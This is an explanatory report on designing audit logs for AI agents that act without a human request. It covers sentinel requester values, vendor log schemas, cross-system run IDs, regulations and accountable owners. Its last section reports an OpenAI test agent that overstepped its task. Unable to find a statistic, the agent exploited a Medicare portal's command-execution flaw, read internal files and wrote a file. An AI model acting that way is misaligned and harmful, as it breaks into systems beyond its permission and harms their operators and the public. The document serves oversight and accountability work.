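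When a person starts the work, Raut's flow produces a token with the user as `sub` and the agent as `act`. When a schedule or an event starts it, the agent logs in with its own credentials. The subject is then typically the agent, and the `act` claim is absent. For Dana's nightly run, the token would name the agent and wouldn't mention Dana.

Raut's version from April instead had one field for the agent and another, `principal`, for the person or system that initiated the action. An autonomous agent could leave out `principal`. The newer rule is better for a log because an empty field could mean either that no user existed or that a program failed to pass the name on.

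The newer rule can still name the wrong person, because the token service takes the subject from whatever subject token it receives. If the nightly agent still has an old token of Dana's and a service passes it along, the resulting token will name her as the subject. The company can prevent this by not storing users' tokens where scheduled runs can reach them.

Naming the agent as the subject records that the agent used its own authority. It doesn't mean that the agent should count as the requester, so the requester field still needs a sentinel identity.

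### What four products record

Several companies have added agent fields to their audit logs, but none of the schemas below has separate fields for the requester, the actor, the approver and the credential owner.

#### GitHub

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four key fields for the actions of agents in a company's log:

- `action` contains what the agent did, such as creating a pull request.
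- `actor_is_agent` is always true for these events.
- `agent_session_id` identifies the session that produced the event, if there was one.
- `user` contains "the person who initiated the agentic event".

This separates the agent from the person, and the session number lets an investigator find everything else the agent did in the same run. But the definition of `user` only covers events that a person initiated, not runs that a schedule started. Dana's company can find out what GitHub writes in that field for a scheduled run by scheduling a harmless task and reading the entry. If the field contains a name, the company should treat that person as a contact for the run until it knows how GitHub chose them.

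#### Microsoft Entra

Entra, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, has an audit log that records who initiated an operation and who performed it. Microsoft has added an `agentType` label to both. Either can be an agent, so the log can represent an operation that an agent started by itself.

The label also shows what sort of agent account was involved:

| `agentType` | Meaning |
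| --- | --- |
| `notAgentic` | An ordinary person, application or service account |
| `agenticApp` | A blueprint, which is the template for a group of agents |
| `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal` | The account that represents the blueprint |
| `agenticAppInstance` | One particular agent |
| `agentIDuser` | A user account that belongs to an agent |

The last type, which lets an agent act as a user, needs the most care because Entra logs activity on these accounts under the same headings as activity on people's accounts, so only the label shows that no person is behind an account. For example, creating one appears as "Add user".

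A program that exports the log can lose that label, because Microsoft's programming interface returns the value `agentIDuser` only if the request includes a particular header. Without the header, the accounts that most resemble people could be the hardest to recognise as agents in the company's copy of the log.

Entra also records a `blueprintId`, which links an agent to its template. Several agents can share a template, so the ID helps to find agents with the same design but can't show which of them acted.

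#### Datadog

Datadog sells software that monitors computer systems and has several agents of its own. Its *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes the clearest separation of the four. When an agent acts for a person, the fields that begin with `@usr` describe the agent and those that begin with `@delegator` describe the person. The field `@evt.actor.mode` records whether the agent was in interactive mode, where a user was present and approved the action, or in autonomous mode, where a system triggered the agent and no user was involved.

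Datadog's log records no delegator for one security agent that works autonomously. A missing delegator means that nobody delegated the action if the mode field is "autonomous". If the mode is missing too, the reader can't tell whether anyone did, because Datadog hasn't yet added these fields to every agent and every type of action.

Interactive mode still combines the requester and the approver. The log would look the same whether Dana had typed the order or accepted the agent's suggestion.

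The new fields also change how people have to search the log. A search for Dana in `@usr` finds only what she did directly. To include what agents did on her behalf, people must also search `@delegator`. A company that keeps its old searches could miss the agents' actions.

Dana's own agent wouldn't benefit much because, according to Datadog, its log doesn't distinguish agents built by customers or other companies from ordinary use of an access key. If such an agent goes through Datadog's MCP server, though, the entry gets an `is_mcp_call` flag and a link to other events from the same session.

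#### Claude Tag

When Claude Tag works in a shared channel, its commits and pull requests show the Claude GitHub App as the author and link to the Slack thread they came from, according to Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*. Most other services show only the service account.

Each private channel has its own identity, but the public channels in a workspace share one. So if Claude changes a record after a request in a public channel, the account name alone can't show which channel the request came from.

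For scheduled work, administrators can open a routine and see which member set it up in the "Created by" field. This helps them find someone who understands the routine. The field applies to the routine as a whole, so it doesn't show that the member asked for what Claude did on a given night.

According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2026, Claude Tag has no per-action log of every task and who asked for it. The article on agent identity lists routines, changes to Claude's memory and network calls as recorded, but not the person behind each task. Claude Tag was in public beta in July, so Anthropic may have added such a log since, and a company that needs one should check before relying on the product.

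Until then, investigators have to work out who made a request from the Slack thread and the attribution line that Claude adds to some posts. Some organisations also get an hourly export of network activity, but it leaves out Git and MCP traffic, through which an agent can change code and use other tools.

| Product | Who acted | Which person the log names | A run that no person started |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
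| GitHub | Marked with `actor_is_agent` | The initiator, in `user` | Not covered by the field's definition |
| Entra | The performer, with `agentType` | The initiator, if a person | An agent can be the initiator |
| Datadog | The agent, in `@usr` | The delegator | Autonomous mode, no delegator |
| Claude Tag in channels | The service account | The routine's creator, in "Created by" | No marker on the action itself |

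If Dana's company collects logs from all four, it shouldn't merge their name fields into one column called "user", because entries from GitHub would list the person who initiated the work there, while entries from Datadog would list the agent.

### Joining the logs of different systems

Even a perfectly kept log in one system is incomplete, because no single system has all the information. Dana's runtime records that the March schedule started the run, but the storage service never receives that information and records only which account moved the files. An auditor who starts from the storage log can't see from it that the schedule started the run.

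The auditor could compare times and account names. That works if only one job used the account at 02:07 and the clocks are synchronized. If a person and two agents share the account, the auditor has to guess.

Auth0 recommends giving each run a number and including it in every system's log. At 02:00 the runtime might assign the number 8841 to Dana's nightly run. It sends the number when it asks the identity provider for a token and again with each call to the storage service. The three logs would then contain:

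| Log | Entry for run 8841 | What the entry leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent runtime | Started by the March schedule, called the tool that moves backups | Whether the files really moved |
| Identity provider | Issued a token for the backup account | What the agent did with the token |
| Storage service | The backup account moved fourteen files | Why the run started |

An auditor who starts from the storage entry can look up 8841 in the runtime's log and find the schedule. The identity provider's entry adds the credential owner and the token's permissions. Together, the three entries distinguish the requester, the actor and the credential owner, where the storage service alone would have recorded one name.

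The run's number should also stay with any request that waits for approval. If the runtime sends a CIBA request to Dana's phone, the identity provider logs whether she approved it, refused it or let it expire. Auth0 advises attaching the run's number to that request, so that an auditor can connect her approval with the action it allowed. If the action happens in a new run, as when Dana approves a saved proposal in the morning, the new run's record should also include the earlier run's number.

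Some products already provide part of this. When another program starts a Claude Code routine, Anthropic's server replies with a session number and a link to the session. A monitoring tool can save both next to the alert that triggered the run. The commit will still carry Dana's name, but anyone who starts from the alert can find the session that made the commit.

A service may have no field for the run's number. If it assigns its own number to each request, the runtime can save that number instead. Otherwise, the company should at least give each agent a separate account, so that matching entries by time takes less guesswork.

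#### The IETF draft on auditing agents

A run number works only if every system passes it on in the same way. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common design. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from September 2026 with no formal standing at the IETF, and its field names are placeholders.

In their design, the user's software, the agent and the service each record their own part. Every record carries a `trace_id`, which is the same throughout the job, and a `parent_id`, which points to the event that led to this one. An `actor` field names whoever acted, and an `on_behalf_of` field names the party they acted for, if any. They suggest passing this information between systems in web request headers such as `Audit-Trace-ID` and `Audit-On-Behalf-Of`.

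The draft has four types of record:

- Interaction records contain prompts, approvals, refusals and other exchanges with the user.
- Action records contain what happened at the point where a call took effect.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, with its limits.
- Authorization transition records show when permissions changed and what caused the change.

Dana's example would produce several of these records. The draft suggests that the format for interaction records could also hold system events, so the first record could be the start of the schedule at 02:00. An action record for the move would name the agent as the actor and point back to that event. Anyone following the `parent_id` fields would arrive at a schedule rather than a message from Dana.

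If she then gave approval at 07:30 to delete the files, an authorization transition record would name her as the actor, with "user approval" as the cause. The record of the deletion would still name the agent. Because the log would show her approval at 07:30, nobody could mistake it for a request made at 02:07.

The draft's sample action record includes a delegation chain that lists a user and then an agent. For the 02:07 move, the chain "Dana, agent" would correctly show where the authority came from, but a hurried reader might think Dana gave the order.

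The draft is also inconsistent about the subject of a token. Its text makes a human user the `sub` of any token for the run, as Raut does, but its sample token puts the agent in `sub` and lists the user in the chain. That may be a slip in an early document, but it shows why a company has to write down what each field means before it joins logs from different products.

#### Whether to believe the joined record

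An `Audit-On-Behalf-Of` header that contains Dana's name is a quotation in the sense of the 1992 paper. If the agent writes the header, it establishes only that the agent claims to act for her. The receiving service should record this as the agent's claim unless a signed token supports it, and even the token proves only that Dana delegated authority to the agent, not that she requested the action. The runtime has to set the run number, because an agent that chose its own could attach its actions to a run that Dana did request.

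Kühlewind and Birkholz assume the agent is untrustworthy. They want each service to record the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports, and they keep the store of audit records separate from the agent. For important actions, they add an outside log where entries can be added but not changed. The storage service's record could then show that an agent had deleted fourteen files it reported moving.

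A status message from the agent's side can't replace such a record. In Anthropic's list of routine runs, for instance, a green status means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error, not that the task succeeded.

According to the draft, its design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the systems conspire. A more ordinary limit is that the storage service can confirm which credential the agent used and what happened to the files, but can't independently confirm what Dana asked for. The requester field depends on the system that received her messages, so that system's log needs the same protection from changes as the others.

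Joining logs also reduces privacy, because an identifier that stays with a job through every service lets those services work out what the agent, and by extension its user, has been doing elsewhere. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it, or using a different one for each service. They would also let a log store a digest of a conversation instead of its text. Dana's company could give the storage service a random number for each run and record in its own protected log which schedule and people each number refers to.

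## How should a log record that no human asked for an action?

With the run's number, an investigator can get from the storage service's log to the runtime's own record of the deletion at 02:07. That record has a requester field, but the deletion had no requester. The runtime can leave the field empty, insert Dana's name because the schedule is hers, or use a sentinel identity. An investigator could draw a wrong conclusion from any of them:

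| Requester field | Possible wrong conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Empty | The runtime lost a name that it should have recorded |
| `dana` | Dana was at work at 02:07 and ordered the deletion, or somebody had stolen her password |
| `system` | The action was routine and no person had any part in it |

### Empty fields and owners' names

Some medical audit formats mark each participant in an event as the requestor or not. According to OEHF, which documents one such format for programmers, software that can't determine the requestor has to mark every participant "false". When FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, adopted a similar field, helenbroberg asked in *2015May core #720* how a reader could tell whether a participant hadn't requested the event or nobody knew who had. The committee voted 10–0 to change nothing, because it intended the field for the unusual case in which the software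 knows who initiated the event. Dana's colleagues would consult the field after every incident, so they need to be able to tell the two apart.

An empty field can also mean that a person has left. GitLab, which makes code-hosting software, used to have this problem with deploy tokens, which let a machine fetch a project's code. If a company deletes a token creator's account, GitLab's database empties the field that held the creator's ID number.

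GitLab's developers used to name the token's creator in the audit log. *Implement proper attribution to deploy token audit events* explains that this hides that a token was used at all. They now record the token's name, and an investigator can find the creator in the separate entry for the token's creation. Dana's log can likewise point to the March schedule, which has its own record of who wrote it.

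### Reserved identities in existing software

#### Linux

When somebody logs in to a Linux machine, the system gives their session a login identifier, and every program they start inherits it. Services that start with the machine aren't started by a login, so their identifier is "unset". According to the Linux manual page *audit.rules(7)*, the audit system stores this as −1, which prints as 4294967295 because user numbers can't be negative.

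Red Hat's *What does "auid=4294967295" mean in the RHEL audit log?* describes a customer who took that number for an invalid user ID. The value, which means "unset", is also ambiguous, because it can mean that nobody logged in or that the machine failed to identify somebody. In *why auid always unset?*, Steve Grubb (2013), who maintains the audit tools, told a user that services and system events normally have this value. If it appears on something a logged-in person did, however, the machine has a configuration fault. Harris (2011), in *user showing up as unset*, described a program that started automatically and let people open a terminal, where their login identifier stayed unset.

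It may not even cover Dana's nightly agent. Grubb's *pam_loginuid(8)* lists cron, a Linux scheduler, among the programs that should set the login identifier. If cron starts the agent under Dana's account, the agent's actions could therefore carry her identifier even though she didn't log in that night.

#### Cribl and Panther

Cribl's log-processing software has a user called `system` for background work with no "human user context". Nobody can log in as this user, according to Cribl's *Service Accounts*, which describes version 4.16. The software also uses an `admin` user for automated work, but on a company's own servers a person can log in as `admin` in an emergency, so the name alone doesn't show whether a person or the software acted.

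Panther, a security monitoring product, records its own actions under a fixed identifier made up almost entirely of zeros. Enough customers wondered about it that the company published a help article, *Why do I see an unknown system actor ID*, which tells them to disregard the identifier and allow-list it.

But a person usually sets off the event. In Panther's example, somebody changes a user from analyst to administrator in the company's central login system, and Panther logs the new role when that user next logs in. A customer who ignores all such entries could miss an attacker's promotion to administrator, unless they also watch the login system's log. Panther's identifier correctly shows that its software made the change, but the entry should also point to the event that caused it.

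#### Omnigraph

Omnigraph, a database, uses the reserved name `omnigraph:recovery` when it automatically repairs an interrupted write. According to Omnigraph's *Audit & Actor Tracking*, people can search for that name to separate machine repairs from operators' changes. The name is easier to understand than Panther's zeros. Omnigraph's server works out the actor from the login token, so a client can't choose its own name. On the command line, users declare a name, and if they don't, the log records no name.

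Cribl, Panther and Omnigraph use their reserved names for the actor. Dana's runtime already has the agent as its actor and needs the reserved value for the requester.

The log could instead name a machine as the requester. DICOM (2026), the standard for medical images, permits this when a timer logs somebody out. That works for a timer because it makes only one kind of request. If the log listed Dana's agent as the requester, a reader would have to recognise that the name belonged to a machine, and couldn't tell whether another agent had instructed it to act.

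### Values and rules for a sentinel

When the runtime can't name a requester, it could use one of three values:

| Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `none:scheduled` | A schedule started the run, and no request for an action arrived during it |
| `none:event` | An event in the company's own systems started the run, and no request arrived during it |
| `unknown` | Somebody may have asked, but the runtime can't establish who or for what |

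Separate values show the investigator where to look next. `none:scheduled` points to the schedule, and `none:event` points to whatever caused the event, such as the role change in Panther's example. `unknown` isn't a sentinel identity, because it leaves open whether a human asked. Since every valid record has a value, an empty requester field always indicates a fault.

#### A reserved namespace

No person's account may have a name that begins with `none:`. GitLab gives deploy tokens the author number −2 because its software would otherwise read a token's own number as a user's number, and the log would name an unrelated person. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, reserves names that begin with `system:` but leaves it to administrators to keep the prefix out of usernames. Dana's company should make its account system automatically reject usernames that begin with `none:`.

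A word also works better than a number for recording that no human asked for an action. Linux audit rules for real people typically select login identifiers of 1000 or more. *Why exclude unset auid in STIG rules* (Grubb, 2016) explains that this range includes 4294967295, the value for an unset identifier, so the rules have to exclude it explicitly. The unset value can also be written as −1, which the software once converted to the wrong number on 32-bit machines. A search for it then returned every event in the log (Grubb, *searching on auid = -1 results in all events*). Grubb's team fixed the search in 2011.

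#### No login and no permissions

If a person could log in as `none:scheduled`, the value would be as ambiguous as Cribl's `admin`. `none:scheduled` also needs no permissions, because the agent acts through its own service account. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* warns that Kubernetes automatically assigns roles to its built-in `system:` groups, some with extensive permissions. If `none:scheduled` had permissions like these, a faulty access check that looked at the requester's permissions instead of the agent's could allow the deletion.

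Unexplained system accounts with broad powers also worry administrators. In *What is the purpose of an "admin bot"?*, a GitLab administrator asks about a bot with administrator rights that had appeared a few days earlier and that they couldn't edit. GitLab later acknowledged that it hadn't documented what the bot did, which could affect customers with strict compliance duties. Dana's company should publish the meaning of each reserved value where people read the log.

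#### Assignment by the server

The runtime has to set the value and reject any attempt by anyone else to set it. Otherwise, an agent could carry out an order from Dana and log the action as `none:scheduled`, which would hide her part in it.

sudo had a related fault until October 2019. It accepted a reserved user number from the person running it. Under some configurations, that person could run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine, even if the rules excluded root. The log then listed the reserved number instead of root, according to Miller (2019), in *Sudo*. Miller's fix, *sudo changeset 11801:83db8dba09e7*, makes sudo treat the number as invalid.

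#### A separate type field

A field for the actor's type lets people filter the log without knowing every reserved name. LogScale's *humio-audit Actor Structure* describes a field called `actor.type`, whose values include a user, the system itself and several kinds of access token. The log contains a username only if a user triggered the event, so when the name is missing, readers can tell why from the type. GitLab now also records a type. When a machine uses a deploy key, the entry has the author number −3 and the class `DeployKey`, according to GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples*.

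Dana's company doesn't need a separate sentinel for each agent, because it can search for an agent by its name in the actor field. A Linux user had a similar idea in 2021 and wanted a separate login identifier for one service to make it easier to trace. Steve Grubb advised against it because the audit tools would treat the identifier as a login, and suggested filtering by program instead.

### Software that expects a person

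A sentinel, or placeholder name, can break programs that expect every name in a log to have an account. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, credited some of its own edits to a user called "MediaWiki default", but nickpj reports in *Create the 'MediaWiki default' user on wiki creation* finding no entry for that name in the user table. A report that joins the edits to that table could silently omit them.

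Other failures are easier to notice. GitLab's *Undefined method `group_runners' when navigating to a group's audit events page* records that some people couldn't open the audit page for a group of projects because the software failed while building a link to an author that was a machine credential. GitLab also had to withdraw a new audit feature in version 18.3 because part of its software recognised only usernames, so operations by machines flooded the logs with errors. GitLab's *Source Code* describes the repair, which took until version 19.0. In the meantime, GitLab enabled the feature only for human users.

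Filters can hide activity that a security team needs to see. On Linux, the usual rule for monitoring people excludes events with unset user identifiers, which also excludes the web server's activity (Grubb, 2020, *httpd auid = -1*). Wyatt (2016), in *Why exclude unset auid in STIG rules*, objected that this seems to assume nobody has broken into a service. If Dana's security team filters out `none:` entries to concentrate on staff, it won't see her agent's deletions, so it needs a second view for unattended runs.

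If a company creates a dummy account for the sentinel so that joins work, it has to exempt that account from any process that manages staff accounts. GitLab says its automatic job for deactivating dormant users also deactivated bots that projects relied on, and that a customer complained this had affected its deliveries.

Several other functions need a different field once the requester is no longer a person:

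| Function | Problem with `none:scheduled` | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notifications | The message reaches nobody | Notify the schedule's current owner |
| Rate limits | All scheduled agents share one allowance, and a busy one can block the rest | Set a limit for each actor |
| Per-user reports | The sentinel looks like the busiest employee | List unattended runs separately |
| Access checks | The sentinel has no permissions, so every call fails | Check the agent's credential |

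A rule that people can't approve their own requests can fail when a schedule starts the agent. Agno gives the example of a $10,000 refund, which the user who asked for it shouldn't approve. If the runtime only compares the approver with the requester, Dana can always approve her own scheduled agent's calls, because "dana" never equals `none:scheduled`. For actions that need a second person, the runtime should also compare the approver with the schedule's creator.

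### The record of Dana's refused deletion

The runtime could write this record when it refuses the deletion:

```
run:               8841
proposed:          02:07
action:            delete fourteen backup files (list and digest attached)
trigger:           schedule "nightly checks", 02:00
requester:         none:scheduled
requester_type:    no_human
actor:             agent "nightly-maintenance"
credential:        service account "svc-nightly"
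schedule_creator:  dana
decision:          refused, 02:08
decided_by:        runtime, under the ask rule for deletions
reason:            approval required, no approver available
approver:          (empty)
result:            not executed
```

The approver field can stay empty because `decided_by` and `reason` account for it. The record names Dana only as the schedule's creator.

If the company queues the call instead, the first record has the decision "held". The runtime adds a second record when somebody decides and leaves the first as it was. With an automated reviewer, one record is enough. These fields change:

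| Field | Dana approves at 09:00 | An automated reviewer allows it at 02:07 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `decision` | Approved, 09:00 | Allowed, 02:07 |
| `decided_by` | Dana, through her logged-in session | The reviewer, with its model, version and policy |
| `reason` | Her comment, if she left one | The reviewer's explanation |
| `approver` | `dana` | Empty |
| `result` | What the backup service confirms | What the backup service confirms |

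The requester remains `none:scheduled` in both cases, because approving a call isn't requesting it. If Dana instead uses a saved proposal to start a new run in the morning, that run's record names her as the requester.

The record of an approved call should also show what the runtime checked. UT Austin's lecture recommends a receipt in three parts: the intended action and its predicted effects; the approver's identity and the rechecked preconditions; and the effects the system observed afterwards. If a backup goes missing, the company can then see whether Dana approved the wrong list or the agent deleted something that wasn't on it.

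### Hard cases

#### The user started the run and left

Suppose Dana types "free some space on server 4" at 17:30 and goes home, and the agent proposes a deletion at 23:00. On Linux, the agent would still have her login identifier, because programs inherit it from the session that started them (Grubb, 2006, *AUDIT_SETLOGINUID(3)*). The identifier helps an investigator find the session, but it doesn't show that she asked for the deletion.

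Dana would be the requester if she had typed the exact deletion command at 17:30, even if she had left by the time the agent ran it at 23:00. Her actual message is vaguer, and the runtime can't reliably determine whether it covers these fourteen files. A model's opinion on that would add no evidence beyond her own words. The runtime should therefore write `unknown` and link to her message as the trigger, so that an investigator can read what she typed.

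#### The schedule's creator has quit

If Dana leaves the company, the requester is still `none:scheduled`, because she didn't request the nightly actions before she left either. The `schedule_creator` field should keep her name and account number as they were in March. If the log stored only a link to her account, deleting the account would erase the record of who created the schedule, as it did for GitLab's tokens.

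The company shouldn't replace Dana's name with her successor's or a bot's. GitLab once credited snippets of code to a migration bot when the original author was no longer available, according to GitLab's *Internal users*. An investigator can't tell from the bot's name who wrote a snippet. The company should record Dana's successor in a separate field for the schedule's current owner, with the date of the change. It also must not give her old account number to a new employee, or the March schedule will appear to be theirs.

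#### An outsider's email triggered the run

The runtime can't reliably tell whether the email that started an agent asked for the action the agent proposes. Suppose a customer writes that test results have stopped arriving, and the agent that handles the email finds the full disk and proposes the deletion. Recording `none:event` would be natural, since the customer asked for help and not for a deletion. If the email had included the sentence "delete the old backups", a human would have asked for the deletion, although one with no right to.

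The log should therefore use `unknown` for every run that an outside message starts. The trigger field can hold the message's number and the sender's address, marked as unverified. If an attacker puts Dana's address on the email, the log names her only as the claimed sender. An investigator who sees `unknown` next to an outside email knows to read that email first.

#### One agent called another

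Suppose the nightly agent finds the full disk and tells a sub-agent to delete the fourteen files. The parent agent is a principal and asked for this particular action, so the sub-agent's record should name the parent as the requester and the sub-agent as the actor.

That record alone doesn't show whether a person gave the parent the order. A second field, `original_requester`, can hold the value from the start of the chain, here `none:scheduled`. If Dana had ordered the deletion through the parent that afternoon, the field would contain her name. With only one field, the runtime would have to leave out either the parent agent or the fact that no human asked.

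The runtime should copy the original value from the parent's run record rather than rely on the parent to supply it, because the parent could get it wrong. If the parent runs at another company and its record isn't available, the runtime should record `unknown`. A person there may well have asked for the deletion, and `none:scheduled` would rule that out without evidence.

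## Who answers for an action that no human requested?

A critic could fairly object that listing `none:scheduled` as the requester in Dana's record lets everyone at her company avoid responsibility. If a backup disappears, Dana can say she didn't request the deletion, her manager can say he never heard of it, and the company can blame the system. The value might also encourage carelessness, because a manager who wants a risky cleanup without being named could schedule an agent and wait for it to propose the deletion. Naming Dana as the requester of everything the agent does would be inaccurate, but it would at least give her a strong reason to watch the agent.

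The company can answer this objection by recording the accountable owner in a separate field. People can be at fault without requesting the deletion, for example by writing a careless rule, ignoring a warning or giving the agent too much access. The owner has to explain the deletion, organise the repair and change the agent. The manager's trick also fails if the log keeps the text of the schedule and the history of its rules, since these show what he set up.

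### An owner who knew nothing about it

Suppose the company makes Dana's manager, Omar, the accountable owner. He was also asleep at 02:07 and has never heard of the fourteen files. If an export of the log puts his name in a column called "user", a colleague may well repeat the earlier mistake and think he ordered the deletion. A field called `accountable_owner` records instead that Omar answers for the agent, which is true whether or not he knew about the deletion.

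The company can reduce the remaining risk by naming a post instead of a person. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* (2025) names the General Manager, Telecommunication Modernisation, Automation and Architecture, as the accountable official for the agency's own use of AI. That official oversees high-risk uses and the agency's compliance with government policy. Few readers would assume that the holder of such a post had typed the command. A post also outlasts staff changes, though the company still needs a dated list of who held it.

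The arrangement is fair only if Omar agreed to it and can stop the schedule, change the agent's permissions and see the list of refused calls. Without those powers, he would be blamed for actions he can't control. Ignorance is a weaker excuse once he has them. If the agent proposes deleting backups ten nights in a row and Omar never opens the reports, he answers for that neglect even though he requested none of the deletions.

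### What official texts require

#### The EU AI Act

The Act's main logging and oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Dana's maintenance agent probably isn't high-risk, so her company can treat these articles as a guide to good practice.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For most systems, the article doesn't require the log to name whoever requested an event. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the log must identify the people who verified the results.

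Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use, disregard its output and stop it. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no general rule for an approval request that nobody answers. For biometric identification, though, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border uses may be exempt, but where the rule applies, the organisation can't act if two reviewers aren't available.

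Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A deployer therefore needs a person in charge of oversight, but it doesn't have to put that person's name beside every action.

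These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

#### NIST SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to.

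NIST control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects involved. Under NIST's definition, a subject can be a process or a device, so naming the nightly agent is enough if no person took part. If Dana approves the deletion at 09:00, she is involved, so the record should identify her.

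Control AU-10 covers non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that someone can't credibly deny performing an action. The organisation chooses which actions the control covers, and needs proof that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed them. This works well for Dana's approval, because the company can tie her decision to her logged-in session.

The wording fits the 02:07 call awkwardly, because the agent arguably acts on Dana's behalf without a request from her. The company can still prove that the agent made the call by giving the agent a key that nothing else holds. AU-10 doesn't require the company to list Dana as the requester.

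Another control, AC-2, requires organisations to assign account managers, and its list of account types includes service accounts. Somebody therefore has to manage `svc-nightly`, though that person's name needn't appear in each log entry.

| Text | Where it requires a person | Where an identified process is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | The log of a biometric identification must identify the people who verified it | Other high-risk logs need no named requester |
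| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, and two must normally confirm a biometric match | Other actions need no individual approval |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer must assign people to oversight | The duty to keep logs adds no names to them |
| SP 800-53, AU-3 | The record must identify any person involved | The agent's identity is enough if nobody else was involved |
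| SP 800-53, AU-10 | The organisation must be able to prove who gave an approval, if it covers approvals | The control also accepts a process acting for an individual |

### Guidance written for agents

NIST has begun separate work on agents. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it asks how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, and seeks comments on how to handle delegated authority, make logs of agents' actions resistant to tampering, and connect those actions to a human's authorisation. The paper is preparation for a possible project and contains no instructions for an agent running while the human is asleep.

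Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access beforehand, to decide which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval, and to guard against reviewers who approve out of habit. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to someone accountable, which supports having separate fields for the actor and the owner in the audit log.

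The framework's advice on approval covers where to place checkpoints and how to keep the reviewer alert. It doesn't specify what a runtime should do when nobody answers an approval request, so the company has to write that rule itself.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the site, kept the site separate from the systems that handle people's claims.

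OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding the figure, it discovered that it could make the portal's server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file.

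Most of the timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The date of the first technical talks comes from Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
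| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| 22 September | OpenAI and the agency hold their first technical talks |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

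Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI documented the break-in, and another four before it emailed the agency. The email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials.

As with Dana's schedule, somebody had set up the work but had not asked for the harmful action. Naming the author of the skin medicine question in the log as the requester of the break-in would be as wrong as naming Dana. The agent got in without an account, so the portal had no account name to record.

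#### What the company and officials said

OpenAI's first explanations came close to blaming the system. A spokesperson told Information Age that the models "took actions we did not intend" (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI later apologised for both the unauthorised access and its own response to it, and described helping Australia develop ways to disclose such incidents as one way to "take accountability".

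Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said the company had wanted more facts before it contacted anyone. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. An accountable owner should therefore be responsible for deciding whom to tell and how soon. Kwon said OpenAI had since added live monitoring and had reported another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

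Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese called the breach unacceptable, criticised the delay, and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

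Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, rejects ignorance as a defence. He says in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

#### How OpenAI traced the action

After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and evaluation. Public accounts describe this search only in outline. Information Age reports that it covered "billions" of runs, and that by October OpenAI was using its own models to go through about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

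These accounts don't show which record first revealed the Medicare break-in, or whether the portal's own logs matched OpenAI's. Services Australia's confirmation of the vulnerability established that someone could have broken in this way, but it isn't independent proof that this agent did. The government hasn't released the full report of its review.

OpenAI's description of the damage also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement, as IT-Online reports it, includes credentials among what the model retrieved. The agency needed its own record of what left the server. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend keeping such a record for any service that agents use.

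Outsiders can sometimes trace agents without the company's logs. Transluce, an AI research organisation, found three other episodes from May and June in which agents looked for weaknesses in websites. It directly linked only two of them to agents attributed to OpenAI, according to Diario TI.

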